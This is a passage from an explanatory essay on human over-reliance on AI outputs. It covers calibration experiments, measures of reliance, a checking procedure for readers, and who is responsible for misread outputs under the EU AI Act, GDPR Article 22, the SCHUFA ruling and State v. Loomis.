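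Participants saw the same AI's predictions in one of three forms. One group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". A second saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 100% because the model was nearly always right. A third saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious because the model had learned from human judgments.

Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. At the start, the typical gap between participants' stated probabilities and the real frequencies was about 25 percentage points in every group. It fell to about 20 in the cautious group and did not change in the others. By the paper's estimates, when a typical participant in the cautious group gave a 95% chance that a cell was a blast, it was a blast about 70% of the time before the practice and 83% afterwards. Accuracy rose by about three or four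 points in each group, with no clear difference between them. The cautious group seems mainly to have learned to give less extreme probabilities in general, which doesn't require knowing which cells are difficult.

This is a problem for designers because the same number can't serve both purposes well. A doctor deciding about a patient needs the calibrated probability. If the display reads 70% when the AI is right 94% of the time in such cases, the doctor may reject good advice or order a needless test. A student who will later work without the AI learns more from the cautious number, because someone who is right about 70% of the time shouldn't be as certain as a machine that is right 94% of the time. One solution would be to use different displays for training and clinical work, and to tell students that the training display understates the AI's accuracy. Nobody knows yet whether the training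 display would still teach students anything if they were told this. The experiment tested novices soon after practice, and it didn't test whether better calibration made them better at using an AI.

### What makes a fair test of a reader

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, describe three common measures of reliance. The simplest is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, but this includes cases in which they would have given the same answer anyway. *Switch fraction* avoids that by recording people's first answers and counting how often they change to the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

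weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55, they have moved 15 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. None of the three measures shows whether the person was right to change their answer, so researchers have to calculate them separately for correct and incorrect advice.

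*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* shows how reporting only one of the two figures can mislead. In this experiment, an AI disagreed with people's first answers, and the researchers presented it to some participants as socially intelligent. This raised switching from a right answer to a wrong one from 24% to 32%, and from a wrong answer to a right one from 26% to 39%. The first increase alone would make the effect look harmful, but for every 100 disagreements, people lost about five more right answers and gained about five more. They were more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging when to follow it.

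Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice can also change the behavior researchers are trying to measure. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order, which is one of Buçinca's forcing designs. These studies may therefore underestimate how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use, when the chatbot usually answers first. Researchers can instead estimate what people would have answered on their own from a comparison group that answers the same questions without AI, so nobody has to answer twice.

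The comparison group should also work under the same conditions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, warn that people who are in a hurry or don't care about the task can look over-reliant when they are just making little effort. Highly motivated people may instead check answers that don't need checking. 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, so their results may not apply to experts such as radiologists or judges.

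Testing one person's skill is harder than comparing groups, because the AI may do the work. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of simply sending in the AI's own answer the *AI floor*, c. If a person with a given level of skill passes a question with probability P, the floor multiplies what the question reveals about that person by

1 − c / P

If pasting the question into a chatbot succeeds 60% of the time and a skilled candidate succeeds 80% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or a quarter, so an examiner would need about four times as many questions for the same precision. If the chatbot always succeeds, the examiner learns nothing about the candidate from the question. Examiners have to measure the floor again whenever the model changes, and they have to use the best lazy strategy, not just the most obvious one. Peh and colleagues are designing a commercial-style standard of this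 kind, so they have an interest in its success, but the formula follows from ordinary test theory.

They also recommend testing people's understanding with the AI switched off, and scoring checking tasks with *signal detection theory*, which gives separate measures of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how willing they are to accept answers in general. By its standard formula, the suspicious reader in the first table accepts far fewer wrong answers than the reader with no remedy, but is hardly any better at telling them from right ones.

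Such methods work best when each answer is either right or wrong. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a chatbot's answer can be partly right, and advice about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer to compare it with. A fair test of how well someone reads long answers would have to score each claim separately, including correct claims that the reader rejected.

### A procedure for readers

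Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure but not the whole. It takes effort, so it makes sense for decisions where a mistake would matter.

1. Write down your own answer, and how sure you are, before you look at the output. This was one of the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance in Buçinca's experiment, and it preserves a judgment that the AI hasn't influenced.
2. Find out how often the system is right on cases like this one. The physicians in the nudge trial saw a figure of this kind, although theirs was for medical test sets in general. The more often the system is right, the better you have to be at spotting its errors for overruling it to pay.
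3. Look for a reason to doubt this particular answer, such as a contradiction in the explanation or a different answer from another model. Treat agreement between models as weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can share a mistake.
4. Choose the cheapest check that would expose an error, and prefer evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people rely less on wrong answers when checking is easy, and the original document beside an answer is often easier to check than the AI's reasoning. If the whole answer is too long to check, divide the work and keep the parts you know best.
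5. If you still disagree and can't check further, keep your own answer only if the confidence you wrote down in step 1 is higher than the system's record in step 2. Be careful with that confidence if you are new to the subject: the blood-cell novices who said 95% were right only about 70% of the time.
6. When you learn the truth, record both the wrong outputs you accepted and the right ones you rejected. If you reject right outputs too often for an AI this accurate, become less suspicious, even if you are proud of the errors you caught.

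## Who answers for a misread output?

In the United States, a person who misreads an output may have to answer for it in court. In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, for example, a judge has let a man sue the detective who allegedly arrested him based only on a face match. European law on AI instead puts most of the duties on the company that makes a system and the company or public body that uses it. Which approach is fairer depends largely on what the reader could have done differently.

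### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules about how people read the outputs of systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include many systems for policing, education, hiring and medicine. The Act calls the company that makes a system its *provider* and an organisation that uses it a *deployer*.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must make the output clear enough for deployers to interpret and use appropriately. Their instructions must state how accurate the system is, by what measure, and what could reduce that accuracy. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, in *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, point out that the EU AI Act doesn't specify how detailed this information must be.

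Even very detailed instructions would leave out some of what users need to interpret an output. A provider can disclose how often its face matcher confuses two people, but the share of matches that are correct also depends on the size of the police database and how often the wanted person is in it, and the provider may know neither.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that they can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight particularly targets risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity.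 Overseers therefore have to deal with the errors that others failed to prevent, which may well be the hardest to spot.

If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule as disproportionate. The second check may therefore be missing when a false match can lead to an arrest.

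Deployers also have duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Police may not rely solely on a face search of recorded images to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone, and they must document each search in the case file. That would give defence lawyers a record to request, which matters because lawyers in some of the American cases accuse police of hiding the match.

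None of these three articles puts a duty directly on the person who reads the output. A deployer that assigns an untrained reader breaks the rules, but a trained reader who makes an honest mistake does not.

The duty to make readers aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers means it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Flawed advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, so awareness doesn't guarantee accuracy. A regulator could instead ask for evidence of how well readers perform. A deployer could plant errors in its readers' ordinary work, then count how many they caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't require such a test.

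The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

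Many older systems will stay exempt from the rules for longer. A provider that sells the first copy of a hiring system in early 2027 can still sell the same model in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Its customers are exempt too. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

The same amendment softened a duty that had applied since February 2025, which was to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Organisations now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

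### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, prohibits, with some exceptions, decisions that significantly affect someone if software makes them without real human involvement. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) makes it risky for a company to try to avoid this prohibition by having an employee approve each result.

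In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

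Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating a score. Everyone accepted that the processing was automatic. The effect was significant because, according to the referring German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

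The court also wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it. After the ruling, such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person has a right to human intervention and can contest the decision.

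The case was about a credit agency, so the court didn't rule on an employee who signs off on a score within a single company. Its reasoning suggests that the signature would matter little if nearly every low score ends in a refusal, because the employee rarely affects the result.

It is less clear how much influence is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, and "draws strongly" has no numerical definition. Counting how often people agree with the score would not measure its influence, because the judge in Dane County agreed with most recommendations even without seeing them. A better test would be whether a different score would have changed the decision, as Lee and colleagues measured in college admissions.

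This legal test can conflict with accuracy. A clerk who rarely overrules a very accurate score may be reading it as well as possible, but the more closely the clerk follows it, the stronger the argument that the software decided. A lender would be mistaken to respond by making its clerks disagree more often. Article 22 exists partly so that people can get an explanation and challenge a result, and a lender relying on one of the exceptions can offer both while still following the score.

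### A warning with every score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to influence how judges read risk scores. The defendant had objected that a judge used his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also can't be the determining factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges have to give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

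The court required a written warning in any report that contains a score. It must tell the judge that:

- the company has treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret;
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and it needs constant monitoring;
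- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about groups addresses a natural misreading. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But judges get the same warning with every score, so it can't help them tell a wrong score from a right one. It also doesn't show how far to adjust a score, or in which direction.

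The requirement to give other reasons is easy to meet. Loomis's sentencing judge cited the risk tools among his grounds for ruling out probation, and the Supreme Court observed that the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record also supported the sentence. Reasons like these are available in most serious cases, whether or not the score changed the outcome. The CJEU considered what lenders did across many cases. That is better evidence of a score's influence than one judge's stated reasons, because people can usually find reasons for a decision they have already made.

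### What people assume about oversight

All these rules depend on readers being really able to disagree with the output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that they usually are. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists a dozen common assumptions about oversight that it considers unsafe, including that automation doesn't influence human judgment, that explanations improve oversight, and that people and machines work better together.

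Holding the reader responsible also assumes that the reader had the power to overrule the output. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. The rules allowed advisers to override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

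The EDPS also warns against assuming that readers will want to protect the people affected. It describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some got recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

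Its other example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Many employees passed the notices on without properly reviewing them. The EDPS treats this as a problem with the employees' intentions, but it also reports that management had set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A more conscientious employee would have faced the same targets, so the organisation seems mainly at fault.

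The EDPS chose these failures to illustrate its points, so they can't show how often oversight fails. Workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline did resist faulty scores. Their case fits the conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS takes from a 2024 paper by Sterz and others: readers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that suit the role. The AI Act covers the first three, at least in outline. The EDPS adds that readers need enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

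The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as though it were making the decisions itself if readers rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS offers this as practical advice rather than legal interpretation, but the result is much the same as under the SCHUFA ruling.

### Does the reader protect the public or the system?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. If people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, the requirement gives false reassurance and helps governments justify systems they should not use. The argument has some force, since Shi and colleagues found that people often fail to catch an AI's errors. Green would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is justified and that the proposed oversight works.

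This is a strong argument against using oversight as an excuse, but it doesn't show that removing the reader would be better. An agency could drop the reader, keep the faulty algorithm and end up with more errors. The argument works only if the alternative to weak oversight is a better system or no system. The EDPS takes a compatible position, that oversight should add to proper testing and never make up for the lack of it.

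In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. This protects the system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Someone who has to take over suddenly in an emergency is especially exposed to blame, because people do this badly.

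Green describes how the reader's presence makes a system look safe before an accident, and Elish describes how it makes the failure look like human error afterwards. But Elish's idea fits an adviser who had almost no control, because a manager had banned overrides, better than it fits a lawyer who files an invented citation and could have looked it up.

*Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* argues, from a case study of COMPAS, that a judge with a risk score faces a problem whether they follow it or not. Following the score isn't neutral, because it may reflect biased data. Departing from it means defending a personal opinion against something that looks scientific. Departing from a high-risk score is also riskier for the judge than following it, because the score provides a ready-made justification, while a judge who departs from it and turns out to be wrong gets the blame. An explanation attached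 to the score can make this worse, because a phrase like "prior arrests" gives the judge something to cite without showing that the score is right.

The Kentucky evidence supports part of this, since judges became more lenient once they could partly blame a recommendation. But fear of blame doesn't always lead people to follow the machine. Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to divert a defendant from prison, and Almog's freelancers avoided an accurate AI because they feared looking dependent on it. Judges may risk more blame by releasing someone who then commits a crime than by imprisoning someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because the first mistake becomes public and nobody can observe the second. If so, fear of blame gives judges a reason to follow a high-risk score and to override a low-risk one.

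The paper proposes models simple enough for people to inspect, along with a real right to contest the result. An open model would help a defendant find a wrong input or object to a factor, but it would solve only part of the problem because it would not change what happens to a judge who releases the wrong person.

### Where the duty should fall

There are good reasons to keep a human reader responsible. The reader may know things that the system doesn't, as the hotline workers did. Someone who contests a decision also needs to reach a person with the power to change it. Responsibility can also make people more careful. Payment and feedback had that effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, although punishment for being wrong may not work the same way as a bonus for being right.

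The case for holding developers responsible is that only they can correct a fault for every user at once, and often only they know how a score is calculated. But they don't control how customers use the score. For example, a vendor can recommend a threshold, but a police force may choose a different one.

The organisation that uses the system controls most of the other factors, including workload. Suppose a bank gives a clerk 240 automated refusals to review in an eight-hour day, which allows two minutes each, but a proper check takes ten. The clerk can properly check only 48, or one in five. If a wrong refusal gets through among the other 192, the bank made that likely when it set the workload, and disciplining the clerk won't prevent the next one.

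The next table shows who is best placed to provide what a reader needs, and how far the AI Act's three articles on reading cover it.

| What the reader needs | Who can best provide it | Duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the score and the system's error rates | Provider | Article 13 |
| The base rate among the cases examined | Deployer | No explicit duty to measure it |
| A way to override the output | Provider, through design; deployer, through its rules | Articles 14 and 26 |
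| Time to check, and no penalty for disagreeing | Deployer | Article 26 requires "necessary support" but sets no minimum time |
| Care with the case at hand | Reader | No direct duty |

Dividing responsibility this way lets each party show that it did its own part even when the process as a whole fails. After police handcuffed a student over a crisp packet, the software company and the school system each defended the alert process, although the correction had never reached the police. Somebody has to answer for how the parts fit together, and usually only the deployer can.

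That doesn't excuse every reader. Calero Valdez and colleagues ask when people have too little control over an action to be responsible for it. A workable test is whether the reader had the time, information and authority to make a check that would probably have revealed the error. Most lawyers who cite invented cases are responsible by that test, since looking up cases is part of their job. So is a detective who could have asked where the suspect was that day, if the allegations against him are true. The Polish advisers whose managers had forbidden overrides couldn't have changed any decisions even if they had checked every case.
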